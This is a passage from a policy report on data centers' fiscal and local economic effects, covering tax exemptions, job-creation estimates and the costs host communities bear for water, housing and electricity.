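| 2 percent (Bartik's low end) | $8.41 billion | Loss of $3.06 billion |
| 25 percent (Bartik's high end) | $6.43 billion | Loss of $1.09 billion |
| 30 percent (Georgia, 2025) | $6.01 billion | Loss of $0.66 billion |
| 90 percent (Virginia, 2019) | $0.86 billion | Gain of $4.49 billion |

On these figures, state and local governments together gain overall if the but-for share is above about 38 percent. (At a but-for share of 90 percent, the department estimates a gain of only $1.25 billion, because it subtracts the whole exemption from the tax collected, including the part for projects that would not have come without it.) The true threshold is probably higher, because the department's estimates come from a model, built by the state's business recruitment agency, that counts tax from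 jobs that existed before 2024 and leaves out local tax breaks and the cost of public services.

A county with many data centers can gain a lot from an exemption that costs the rest of the state money. Local governments would collect $3.63 billion of the $5.35 billion, mostly in property tax, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. The state's own budget would gain only if the but-for share were above about 60 percent.

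JLARC found that Virginia got back 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of revenue it gave up through the exemption. Cardinal News (2026) points out that JLARC still ranked the exemption second among the state's incentives by the income it generates for workers. If nearly all the investment depended on the exemption, as JLARC believed, repealing it would lose the 48 cents and recover very little of the dollar, so the state would not end up 52 cents better off.

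Georgia's return was much lower. The state's evaluation attributes $41.5 million in state tax to the exemption in fiscal year 2025, about 9 cents for each dollar forgone, although its summary gives the return as 4 percent. Tripling the but-for share to Virginia's 90 percent would raise the return to only about 26 cents. Researchers in the two states must therefore also disagree about something else, such as how much tax each project brings in.

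### Why the estimates differ

Bartik's range covers many industries, and data centers aren't typical of them. A factory needs a particular workforce and may need to be near its suppliers, while many data centers can operate wherever there is enough power and fiber. Sales tax is also a larger share of a data center's costs, because so much of the money goes on servers. In fiscal year 2025, Virginia's exemption saved companies 4 percent of their total investment in the state. These differences are good reasons to expect a higher but-for share than Bartik's, but they don't show that it is as high as 90 percent.

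JLARC itself treated data centers as an exception. A year earlier, its review of Virginia's incentives had discounted their benefits by 90 percent, according to *JLARC*, a Bacon's Rebellion blog post on state policy. JLARC gave data centers a much higher figure because states had begun to compete harder for them. A state that taxes servers stands out when most others exempt them.

The effect of a tax break also depends on the stage of the site search. George Mason University, Old Dominion University and Virginia Tech's *Examining the impacts of Virginia's data center industry and site location criteria* (2022) reports that industry experts thought many developers would drop Virginia from consideration if it ended the exemption. The study also found that power and fiber were the most important criteria when companies chose between local sites. A company might therefore use state taxes to decide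 which states to consider, and then choose a site for its grid connection. In that case, a state exemption could be decisive even if a town's abatement had no effect.

The state's recruitment agency commissioned the study, which relied on 15 interviews and three focus groups. Data center companies took part, and companies that save millions of dollars through an exemption have an obvious reason to call it essential. Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, told The Texas Tribune, "Somebody's giving out money; [the companies] want to be in line."

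JLARC also made its 90 percent estimate in 2019, before power became so scarce. A developer that has found a rare site with a fast grid connection may build there even if it has to pay a 6 percent tax, which is a good reason to doubt that the estimate still applies to the largest projects.

In *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright found that incentives equaled about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62 percent in counties with colocation data centers. They argue that hyperscale companies choose locations for power, land and fiber, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation. However, even 2 percent can decide between two similar sites, since it amounts to $200 million on a $10 billion campus.

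The but-for share also depends on whose revenue is counted. If an abatement moves a data center ten miles across a county line, the share is 100 percent for the winning county and zero for the state. So a county can be right that it needed to offer a tax break, even though the state's taxpayers as a whole gain nothing from it.

Local officials usually have only the developer's word for what it would do without a tax break. Randy Figg, a councilman in St. Joseph County, Indiana, voted for abatements for Amazon's $11 billion campus in 2024. Economic development officials had indicated that the company would otherwise leave (Gerber, 2026, *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*). Figg now thinks Amazon probably would have stayed. The abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026.

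In a much clearer case, QTS asked the development authority in Fulton County, Georgia, for a $45 million tax break on an expansion that was already under way, then withdrew the request after a public outcry. A tax break is very unlikely to cause a project that the company has already started.

### The case for keeping the exemptions

A sales-tax exemption applies again each time a company replaces its servers. According to Hong, the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on business, found that equipment for a $5 billion data center could easily cost more than $1 billion a year. A 6 percent sales tax would add $60 million a year, or $600 million over a decade. A comparison based only on the original construction cost can therefore understate the exemption's importance. Without the exemption, a state can also lose reinvestment in its existing data centers, although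 a company that has paid for a building and a grid connection will be reluctant to abandon them.

The industry also argues that an exemption for servers is ordinary tax policy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told The Texas Tribune that states should treat data centers like any other manufacturer. States often exempt factory machinery because buyers will pay sales tax on the finished product, and taxing the machinery too would tax the same product twice. This is a reasonable argument for exempting servers too, but many states don't charge sales tax on the cloud computing or advertising that data centers help produce, so an exemption in those states leaves both the equipment and the product untaxed.

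Data centers still pay other taxes. Diorio said they contributed $4.5 billion in state and local taxes in Texas in 2024, including $2.3 billion in local taxes, according to Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*. Local tax breaks can also leave most of the property tax bill in place. The Georgia evaluation looked at a small number of projects around Atlanta and described a typical three-building complex worth more than $2 billion. The complex would owe $33.6 million in property tax, and local governments would abate $5.9 million of that, or 18 percent.

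Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that a state could gain from repeal even if half the investment left, because it would tax the other half in full. Virginia's figures support him only in part, because repeal could help the state and still hurt the host communities. If repeal had kept away half the investment there, the state would have collected about $500 million more over the five years in the tax department's estimate. State and local governments together would have collected about $1.1 billion less, since counties would have lost half of their property tax from the projects.

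### The retreat from tax breaks in 2026

Virginia came close to ending its exemption in 2026. The Senate wanted to repeal it, while the House of Delegates wanted to keep it but impose environmental standards on data centers. News From The States reported that the budget passed in June did neither. It created a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use from July 2026 to June 2028.

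A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million under the new tax. The state can collect no more than $600 million a year in total, less than a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal year 2025. Collections would reach that limit when data centers used an average of about 6.2 gigawatts, and further growth would raise no more revenue. The money goes to the state, and counties that host the data centers get no direct share.

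Virginia state senators promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026), and a legislative committee has until December 15 to recommend ways to raise more money from the industry. In February, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker announced a two-year suspension of his state's exemption, citing concern about residents' energy costs. Joan Huffman, who chairs the Texas Senate's finance committee, has called the cost of that state's exemption "unsustainable" and plans to look at repealing or changing it in the session that begins in January 2027.

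Local governments have begun to refuse abatements as well. Several cities and counties in Indiana are now questioning them, and Governor Mike Braun, who supports building data centers, said in November that they shouldn't get local abatements. Indiana still exempts qualifying projects from state sales tax. Justin Ross, a public finance economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials did not understand their bargaining power when the first data centers arrived. That power has probably grown since, because 36 of the state's 92 counties now have moratoriums or bans, leaving developers with fewer places to build.

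In August, the commissioners of Fulton County, Georgia, unanimously opposed new property tax breaks for data centers. *Fulton seeks to stop tax breaks for new data centers near Atlanta* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the vote is not binding, because local development authorities grant the tax breaks and often operate independently of the county. The county may gain more from its recent assessments. It valued its data centers at $3.8 billion in 2026, more than five times the previous year's figure, after reassessing existing ones and adding new ones. The value of the equipment inside rose 261 percent, to $4.2 billion. At those values, each percentage point of abatement costs far more than it did a year earlier.

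In October, the board of Champaign County, Illinois, went further and voted unanimously not to negotiate any abatement, payment in lieu of taxes or other concession for a hyperscale data center, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026). The policy covers only the county's part of the tax bill, so cities and other local governments can still make their own offers. No developer had approached the board about a hyperscale project, which made the promise easier to give than it would be for a county that had already spent two years negotiating with one.

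Towns may also face somewhat less pressure from companies to grant tax breaks. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 not to seek local property tax breaks for its data centers. It had previously received one in Union City, Georgia, worth an estimated $75 million. The pledge doesn't cover state sales-tax exemptions, which are worth much more to the industry in states such as Virginia, and it may not bind a developer that builds a data center and leases it to Microsoft. But it makes it harder for Microsoft's competitors to tell a town that no company would build there without a property tax break.

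## How many jobs data centers bring

Officials often justify tax breaks by the jobs data centers will bring. Published estimates for Virginia range from about 8,000 to about 201,000 jobs. The low figure covers only people who work in the buildings, while the high one also includes people at suppliers and at the shops where data center workers spend their pay.

### Who does the work

Data centers employ the most people during construction. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to build and has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, according to a 2024 review by JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor. A whole campus can take five years or more. If an average of 1,000 people worked on a building for 15 months, they would put in 1,250 years of labor, as much as a permanent staff of 50 does in 25 years.

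About 50 people work full-time in a 250,000-square-foot data center, company representatives told JLARC. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. About half of the data center workers, such as engineers and technicians, work for the data center company or its tenant, and the rest are contractors, including electricians and security guards. Pay averages about $100,000 a year. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will need even fewer people for its size, with more than 13,000 square feet per employee.

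Besides the jobs at its site, which economists call direct, a data center supports indirect and induced jobs elsewhere. Indirect jobs are at businesses that sell to the data center or its builders, such as a concrete plant or a company that services generators. Induced jobs are at the restaurants, shops and dental practices where its workers spend money.

Local residents are most likely to get the work where the area already has workers in the right trades. Many construction jobs need no college degree, and a fully trained electrician in Virginia can earn about $56 an hour. An electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia has expanded its apprenticeship program from 300 to 500 people per course. Workers there can move to another data center when they finish one, which they can't do in a rural county with a single campus. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that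 rural data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. A contract can require local hiring, but that has little effect if nobody nearby is qualified.

### How a model turns spending into jobs

Analysts estimate supplier and spending-related jobs rather than counting them one by one. They use an input-output model, a set of tables showing what each industry in an area buys from every other industry and how much of their pay workers spend there. The analyst enters a new expense, such as $100 million of construction, and the model calculates what the builders buy locally, what their suppliers buy in turn, and how many workers each industry needs for the extra sales. DOAA's evaluation of Georgia's tax exemption used IMPLAN, a common model of this kind.

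A simplified version needs only one number, the share of each dollar that people and businesses spend again in the same area:

Total spending = initial spending ÷ (1 − share spent again in the area)

If 40 cents of each dollar spent stays in the state, the first dollar leads to another 40 cents of spending there, then 16 cents, and so on, for a total of about $1.67. If only 15 cents stays in the host county, the total there is about $1.18. Assuming jobs rise in line with spending, a data center with 100 workers would support 167 jobs across the state, including 118 in the county. The other 49 would be in parts of the state away from the data center.

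An estimate of statewide jobs will also be far too high if it counts all data center investment as spending within the state. JLARC found that equipment makes up 68 percent of data center investment in Virginia and that most of this money goes to companies in other states or countries. Construction, which mostly benefits Virginia businesses, makes up about 20 percent. At those shares, a $10 billion campus would involve about $2 billion of construction.

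Input-output models also generally assume that businesses can hire everyone they need without raising wages. If a data center hires ten electricians away from local homebuilders, the model counts ten new jobs, but the county gains only as many jobs as the number of electricians the homebuilders replace. This matters most in a small county, where one campus can employ all the local electricians.

### Why Virginia's totals differ

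JLARC used a model to estimate that data centers supported 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, while PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) gives a total of 201,100 for 2024.

| Estimate | Who it counts | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC, fiscal year 2023 | Employees and contractors in data centers | Over 8,000 |
| JLARC, yearly average | Construction, including effects on other businesses | 59,000 |
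| JLARC, yearly average | Operations, including effects on other businesses | 15,000 |
| PwC, 2024 | Direct jobs | 49,000 |
| PwC, 2024 | All jobs | 201,100 |

Construction accounts for 59,000 jobs, or 80 percent of JLARC's total. George Mason University (2026) calls these jobs temporary, and they will last only while companies keep building at the same pace. JLARC counts 4,400 of the 15,000 operations jobs as direct. That is about half the number of people who work in the buildings, probably because the model treats contractors as suppliers.

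PwC's total is much higher than JLARC's mainly because it starts with 49,000 direct jobs, about six times the number of people JLARC found working in the buildings. The two must define the industry differently. For operations, PwC adds fewer supplier and spending-related jobs per direct job than JLARC does, about 1.6 compared with 2.4. PwC also adds 31,540 jobs for "cross-state spillover," presumably work that data centers in other states bring to Virginia businesses.

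Job totals from different studies are a poor way to compare states. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimated that data centers supported 95,200 jobs in Ohio in 2024, according to the Georgia evaluation. That is more than JLARC's total for Virginia, which has the largest data center market in the world.

### What happened to employment in host counties

Employment records can show how many jobs a place gained after a data center opened, but not how many it would have gained anyway. Bahar and Wright found that counties that attracted data centers were already growing faster than others. Comparing them with average counties would therefore credit the data centers with growth that was already under way. Researchers in three 2026 studies tried to find a fairer comparison.

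Bahar and Wright compared places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one but then canceled it. Both groups had passed a company's site search, so they should have had similar land, power and growth prospects. The data covered about 1,500 facilities, 52 canceled projects, and county employment and wages from 2003 to 2024. In the first decade after a large data center opened, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but wages did not change.

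Most counties have few data-processing jobs to begin with, so the estimated 56 percent rise comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Data-processing jobs grew around both hyperscale and colocation data centers, but telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale ones, which need more fiber connections and network operations.

The canceled projects are a clever comparison, but there are only 52 of them, and developers cancel for reasons that may also affect employment. If they gave up on places with weak power grids, those places might have grown more slowly anyway, and the estimate would be too high. If well-off residents drove them away, the estimate could be too low. The industry figures also miss some people who work in the buildings, such as guards employed by security companies, who don't count as data-processing employees.

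These results, which Brookings published in August 2026, replaced a much more favorable estimate that people still quote. In May, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026) had reported that data centers raised total private employment by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county after six years, and raised wages by about 3 percent. That version covered about 770 facilities and used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without data centers that matched the host county's past employment. Such a mix can still differ from the host county in its prospects, which are part of why companies choose a site. The revised Brookings summary gives results by industry but not for total employment, so the earlier figure of 4,400 jobs and the revised figure of 100 to 200 are not exactly comparable.

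*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent and wages by 1.1 percent in the first three years. Over the longer term, the gains grew to about 3.5 percent in employment and 5 percent in wages. Metropolitan counties got nearly all of the gains, with 4.1 percent more jobs and 5.5 percent higher wages. The effects were negligible in less populous counties, though Georgia Tech reports a small fall in unemployment there.

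Yue and Zeng argue that cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that data centers need, so more of the spending stays nearby. Counties that attracted several data centers within five years also gained more than those with one. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. In a metropolitan county with 200,000 jobs, a 4.1 percent gain is 8,200 jobs, far more than a few data centers would employ. A gradual rise over many years would also be expected if companies had simply picked counties that were about to grow.

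The rural result is less certain than it looks. NYU Tandon's *Report Finds Most Data Centers in Urban, Not Rural, Areas* puts 97.5 percent of US data centers in metropolitan areas, so estimates for nonmetropolitan counties are based on few sites. A study could easily miss a gain of 100 jobs in a county with 10,000 jobs, although residents would probably notice it.

### Predicting data center growth from fiber lines

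Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used a shift-share design. This method predicts how much data center growth each county should have had, using only facts that a recent local boom could not have caused. The "share" is a characteristic the county already had, and the "shift" is the industry's growth somewhere else. In simplified form:

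Predicted growth = a × (closeness to a fiber junction × growth in China) + b × (share of US urban college population in 1980 × growth in other countries)

The weights *a* and *b* make the prediction fit actual data center growth as closely as possible. Alvarez and colleagues then tested whether counties with more predicted growth also gained more jobs between 1995 and 2020. They measured data center growth by the logarithm of total revenue. A one-unit increase, which means about 2.7 times as much revenue, went with a 3.9 percent gain in total employment.

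The study also checked the results with state fixed effects, which in effect compare each county only with others in its own state. If Texas grew quickly because of oil and also attracted many data centers, this check removes the growth that all Texas counties shared.

| Effect of a one-unit increase, 1995–2020 | Original estimate | With state fixed effects | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
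| Total employment | 3.9% | 2.6% | No |
| Construction employment | 7.1% | 0.3% | No |
| Data-processing employment | 29.4% | 24.6% | Yes |
| Number of businesses | 6.2% | 6.3% | Yes |
| Number of tax returns | 5.9% | 4.2% | Yes |
| Total wages on tax returns | 5.9% | 5.6% | Yes |

The estimate for total employment is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a gain of more than 5 percent. The construction effect almost disappears, at least over 25 years. Alvarez and colleagues found much larger construction gains in the periods ending in 2005 and 2010, but the state check covers only the full period.

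The wage result refers to total wages in a county, which rise when more people work there. In the original estimate, total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, so wages per return barely changed. With state fixed effects, they rose by a little over 1 percent.

The weakest part of this design is its use of the 1980 college population. Big cities and university towns had many college-educated residents in 1980, and they have since grown for many reasons besides data centers, including the rise of the software industry. The estimated effect of data centers would include some of that growth. Another of the study's estimates is that ever having a data center raised a county's total employment by about 19 percent, which is very hard to believe when each data center employs about 50 people.

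Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both county characteristics with measures of how cheaply long-distance fiber could be routed across the terrain and where data centers could connect to it. The new prediction does not systematically track how counties were doing before the data center boom, which is a good sign. They still find gains in total employment, construction and payroll. In their summary of the new results, they do not mention data-processing jobs, the kind of employment that held up best in the original version.

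### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with canceled projects | 100 to 200 in a typical county | Unchanged |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without a data center | Up 3.5 percent in the long term | Up 5 percent |
| Alvarez and colleagues, original | Counties with less predicted growth | Up 3.9 percent per unit of data center growth, uncertain within states | County total up, little change per tax return |

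The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Bahar and Wright's figure of 100 to 200 jobs covers only particular industries, while the other two studies cover all employment. Yue and Zeng examine what happens when a county gets its first data center, while Alvarez and colleagues examine what happens when the data center industry's revenue in a county grows.

The rest of the difference between estimates comes mainly from the choice of comparison. Bahar and Wright's estimates shrank when they began comparing against canceled projects, though they also added hundreds of facilities at the same time. Alvarez and colleagues criticize designs like Yue and Zeng's because companies choose places with good infrastructure and expected growth. Hicks studied only Texas in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. According to Bahar and Wright's May paper, he found no measurable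 effect on total employment there.

A town considering its first data center should probably plan on a gain closer to Bahar and Wright's 100 to 200 jobs than to several percent of local employment. Larger gains are possible in a metropolitan area with many suppliers, but the evidence for them depends on comparisons that tend to overstate how many jobs data centers bring.

A town can learn little from this evidence about the largest AI campuses. Alvarez and colleagues' published estimates stop in 2020 and Bahar and Wright's data in 2024, both before Meta broke ground in Lebanon. A bigger campus employs more people, but not necessarily in proportion to its cost. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, begun in 2017, cost more than $2.5 billion and created more than 300 operations jobs, according to a trade magazine's version of Bahar and Wright's article. The Lebanon campus will cost about four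 times as much but have about the same number of permanent jobs.

### Georgia's corrected job count

In December 2025, Georgia's state auditor credited the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. The next month, the auditor cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641. Capitol Beat News Service (2026) reported that the auditor did not explain the error and that the underlying University of Georgia study still had the old numbers in its table.

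Both figures fell by 70 percent, as WSB-TV noted. According to DOAA's revised audit, the first version of the summary had credited the exemption with all 5,471 jobs, including those at data centers that would have come anyway. The university's researchers had estimated that 30 percent of the jobs, or 1,641, depended on the exemption.

The correction changes how many jobs are attributed to the tax exemption, but it does not show that companies failed to hire 3,830 people. The number attributed depends heavily on the 30 percent estimate. A 2022 evaluation had assumed 90 percent, a figure its researchers took from Virginia. At that rate, the exemption would have accounted for about 4,900 operations jobs.

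The job totals come from IMPLAN, an economic model, not from a count of workers by the auditors. The figure of 5,471 jobs almost certainly includes jobs at other businesses. The researchers had records for 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and they report that a data center almost always has fewer than 100 workers and usually fewer than 50. Even with 100 workers each, those 34 would employ only 3,400 people.

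The exemption requires far fewer jobs. In 2022, Georgia cut the minimum from 20 jobs to five in counties with fewer than 30,000 people and to ten in slightly larger ones, and raised it to 25 everywhere else. The state lowered the minimums to draw data centers to less developed counties. In the smallest counties, a company can meet the state's requirement with five employees, even if local officials were hoping for hundreds.

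### What each job cost Georgia

The revised audit puts the net cost of Georgia's exemption at $42,646 per job. In fiscal year 2025, the state gave up $474.2 million and got back $41.5 million in tax from activity the exemption caused. The per-job figure is the net cost, about $432.7 million, divided by the 10,146 construction and operations jobs.

Most of those jobs are in construction. Dividing the same cost by the 1,641 operations jobs alone gives about $264,000 per job for a single year, nearly three times the roughly $90,000 each job pays. This is a reason for caution if the exemption is meant mainly to create permanent jobs, but the calculation leaves out the value of the construction work. Construction and operations workers together earned $774 million from the activity the audit credits to the exemption, considerably more than the state's net cost.

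Cost per job also depends on the but-for share, which is the share of data center investment that would not have happened without the tax break. If that share were 90 percent, the number of jobs credited to the tax break would triple, tax receipts would rise, and the cost would fall to about $11,500 per job. This figure does not account for workers who would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere, or for the people Georgia could have employed by spending the money on public services.

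This figure is also not directly comparable to the more than $2 million per guaranteed job in the Texas local agreements, because those agreements cover many years of tax breaks.

Georgia's cost-per-job figure leaves out local taxes, the biggest omission for a host community. Counties and cities lose sales tax through the exemption but gain property tax. The typical three-building complex near Atlanta in the state's evaluation would still pay $27.8 million a year in property tax after its abatement.

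## Costs to the host community and the net balance

A data center leaves its host community better off only if its taxes and other benefits exceed the costs to residents. People elsewhere also bear many of the costs but get none of the property tax revenue.

| Cost | Who bears it if nobody compensates them |
|---|---|
| Noise and generator exhaust | Households near the site |
| Lost farmland | Tenant farmers and the businesses that serve farms |
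| Road wear, fire and police calls | City and county taxpayers |
| Water and sewer expansion | Customers of the local water utility |
| Higher rents during construction | Renters within commuting distance |
| An empty building or unused pipes | Local taxpayers and utility customers |
| Higher electricity prices, new power lines | Customers across a utility's territory or a whole regional grid |
| Air pollution from power plants | People downwind, often in distant cities |
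| Greenhouse gases | People everywhere, for decades |

### Noise, farmland and roads

Cooling fans run day and night, and operators must also test diesel backup generators. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so fans that measure 60 decibels at 500 feet would measure about 48 at 2,000 feet. A low hum carries farther and passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched sound, but the scale usually used for noise limits gives it little weight. A data center can therefore comply with the local limit and still keep neighbors awake. Bahar and Wright list noise, strained infrastructure and lost farmland among the costs to communities, but they put no dollar figure on any of them.

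Future campuses may each disturb fewer people. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, found that companies plan to build in census tracts about one-fifth as densely populated as tracts without data centers. They also found that, unlike many other unwanted facilities, data centers do not systematically end up in poorer areas or areas with fewer white residents. But thinly populated places tend to have small water systems and road budgets.

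The price of the land compensates a farmer who sells, but it doesn't compensate a tenant who rented the field or a grain elevator that bought the crop. If all 1,500 acres of Meta's site in Lebanon, Indiana, had grown corn at 200 bushels an acre and $4 a bushel, the campus would displace $1.2 million a year in crop sales. That is small compared with the taxes a campus can pay, but the land will probably never be farmed again.

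Construction trucks do most of the damage to roads. By a common engineering rule of thumb, pavement damage rises with the fourth power of the weight on an axle, so an axle carrying 18,000 pounds does about 6,600 times as much damage as one carrying 2,000. A county road built for light traffic can wear out before the data center opens. The fire department may also need a ladder truck and training for battery fires. The county has to pay for all this before most of the tax revenue arrives. These costs are among the easier ones to recover, though, because their link to the project is clear enough to satisfy the legal tests for exactions.

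### Water and sewer capacity

Data centers will take only about 1 percent of the water that US public systems withdraw in 2030, but a single data center can need more water than a small utility can supply. At the ten US sites compared in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026), cooling the data center would use between 0.2 and 134 percent of the local utility's peak-day capacity. At the site with the highest share, the utility could not supply the data center on the hottest day even if no other customer used any water.

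A utility has to build enough capacity for the hottest day, so a data center's water use on that day matters more than its yearly total. Data centers that cool by evaporation use 6 to 30 times their average on a peak day, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers. Suppose a data center averages 200,000 gallons a day but needs 2 million on the hottest one. The town has to build pumps and treatment works for 2 million gallons a day but sells the data center a tenth of that on an average day. If the town charges only by the gallon, its other customers pay for much of the idle capacity.

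*The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in Georgia, where city systems come under strain long before rivers and reservoirs do, and may pass the cost on to households and small businesses. Evaporation removes 70 to 90 percent of the water a data center takes in, so less water returns through the sewers for treatment, but its minerals are more concentrated. Akinade and colleagues report that Lebanon expects to need six years to expand its system before Meta can have its full supply.

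A closed-loop cooling system recirculates its water, so it needs far less. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) promises one for a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia and compares the remaining water use to an office building's. But cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, which shifts part of the cost from the town's water customers to the region's electricity customers.

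### Housing and house prices

Meta expects more than 4,000 construction workers in Lebanon at the peak. If a quarter of them came from too far away to commute, they would need about 1,000 rooms or apartments. If that demand raised rents by $100 a month for 2,000 households, those renters would pay their landlords $2.4 million more a year. The 2026 county studies measure prices over long periods, so they can't isolate a temporary increase like this one.

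Bahar and Wright find a lasting rise in house prices of 2 to 5 percent, with no change in wages. The owner of a $300,000 house would gain $6,000 to $15,000 on paper. If rents rose in line with prices, a tenant paying $1,200 a month would pay another $24 to $60 a month without earning more.

Alvarez and colleagues found a larger effect in their original study. House prices in the average county rose by 109 percent between 1995 and 2020, and each one-unit increase in data center growth (about 2.7 times as much revenue) added 17.7 percentage points. That made a house about 8.5 percent more expensive than it would have been otherwise, or 6.5 percent when the study compared only counties within the same state. Bahar and Wright's range is safer to use because this estimate has the same main weakness as the study's job figures, which is that it relies on 1980 college populations.

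A countywide average can also hide losses beside the site, where Akinade and colleagues say there is early evidence of an effect on property values. Part of the average gain may come from lower property taxes, because buyers will pay more for a house with a smaller tax bill. A county that counted both the tax cut and the higher prices as benefits would count some of the money twice.

### An empty building or unused pipes

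Utility works last longer than most business plans, so a town can still owe money on them after a data center closes. Suppose a town borrows $40 million at 4 percent for a water plant and repays it over 30 years, at about $2.3 million a year. The data center agrees to cover three-quarters of that but closes after ten years. The town's other customers then owe an extra $1.7 million a year for two decades, or about $215 a year each if there are 8,000 of them. The town might find another user for the plant, but probably not one that needs as much water on hot days.

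Rogers and colleagues list stalled and incomplete projects among the risks states should plan for. No one knows how often this will happen, because the largest campuses are too new to have closed.

### Electricity prices

New customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its plants and lines and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, for a fixed cost of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility can serve them with $100 million a year of new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it needs $500 million a year, the fixed cost rises to 6 cents.

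The first case seems to describe most of the past decade. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated that each 10 percent increase in data center capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. They warn that limits on supply could reverse this effect.

Alvarez and colleagues found that data centers raised electricity prices between 1995 and 2020, but the effect almost vanished when they compared counties within the same state. That check is less informative for electricity than for jobs. A utility often charges the same rates in dozens of counties, so if a data center raised prices across its whole state, a comparison within the state would show no effect. The size of the original effect is also unclear. Alvarez and colleagues treat it as 0.9 percent per unit of data center growth,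 but it may be 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. If their figures are percentages, the average county's price rose only 3.8 percent in 25 years, while US prices rose by about half, or nearly 4 cents.

Both studies mostly cover years when the grid had power to spare. That has changed, above all in the area served by PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant that wins gets the same price, so new demand raises the cost of existing power as well as new power.

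PJM's July 2026 capacity auction reached its price cap, and charges totaled $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centers, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). That is about $94 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory. Households will not pay all of it, since data centers are customers too. Utilities also don't pay the auction price on power from their own plants or long-term contracts (PJM, 2026). Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges over the last four auctions, according to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

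Wholesale prices already include some of this cost. From January through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through these auctions alone, or 9 percent of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount.

Other factors are also raising power prices. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), found that the total cost of wholesale power rose by half in a year. Its figures imply that about 60 percent of the increase came from electricity itself, whose price depends heavily on natural gas, and about a third from the auctions. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame errors in PJM's planning model for $12 billion of unnecessary cost between 2025 and 2027. Their firm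 sells data on power and data centers. Even if they are right, data centers could still have caused much of the increase, because a badly designed auction makes new demand more expensive to serve.

Data centers that are never built can also raise prices if PJM includes them in its forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast.

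*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 announced projects, which would demand 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $197 more a year for a home that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would make up 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges the other 32 percent. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

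The burden is uneven across the country. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a model by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang in which planned data centers reduce output in the rest of the US economy by less than 0.1 percent of GDP. But in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, wholesale electricity prices in the model rise by 20 to 40 percent if nobody builds new power plants. Only 136 counties, about 4 percent of the total, have an announced project, so most of the people who pay those prices live in counties that will collect no tax from these projects.

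### What power promises and special rates cover

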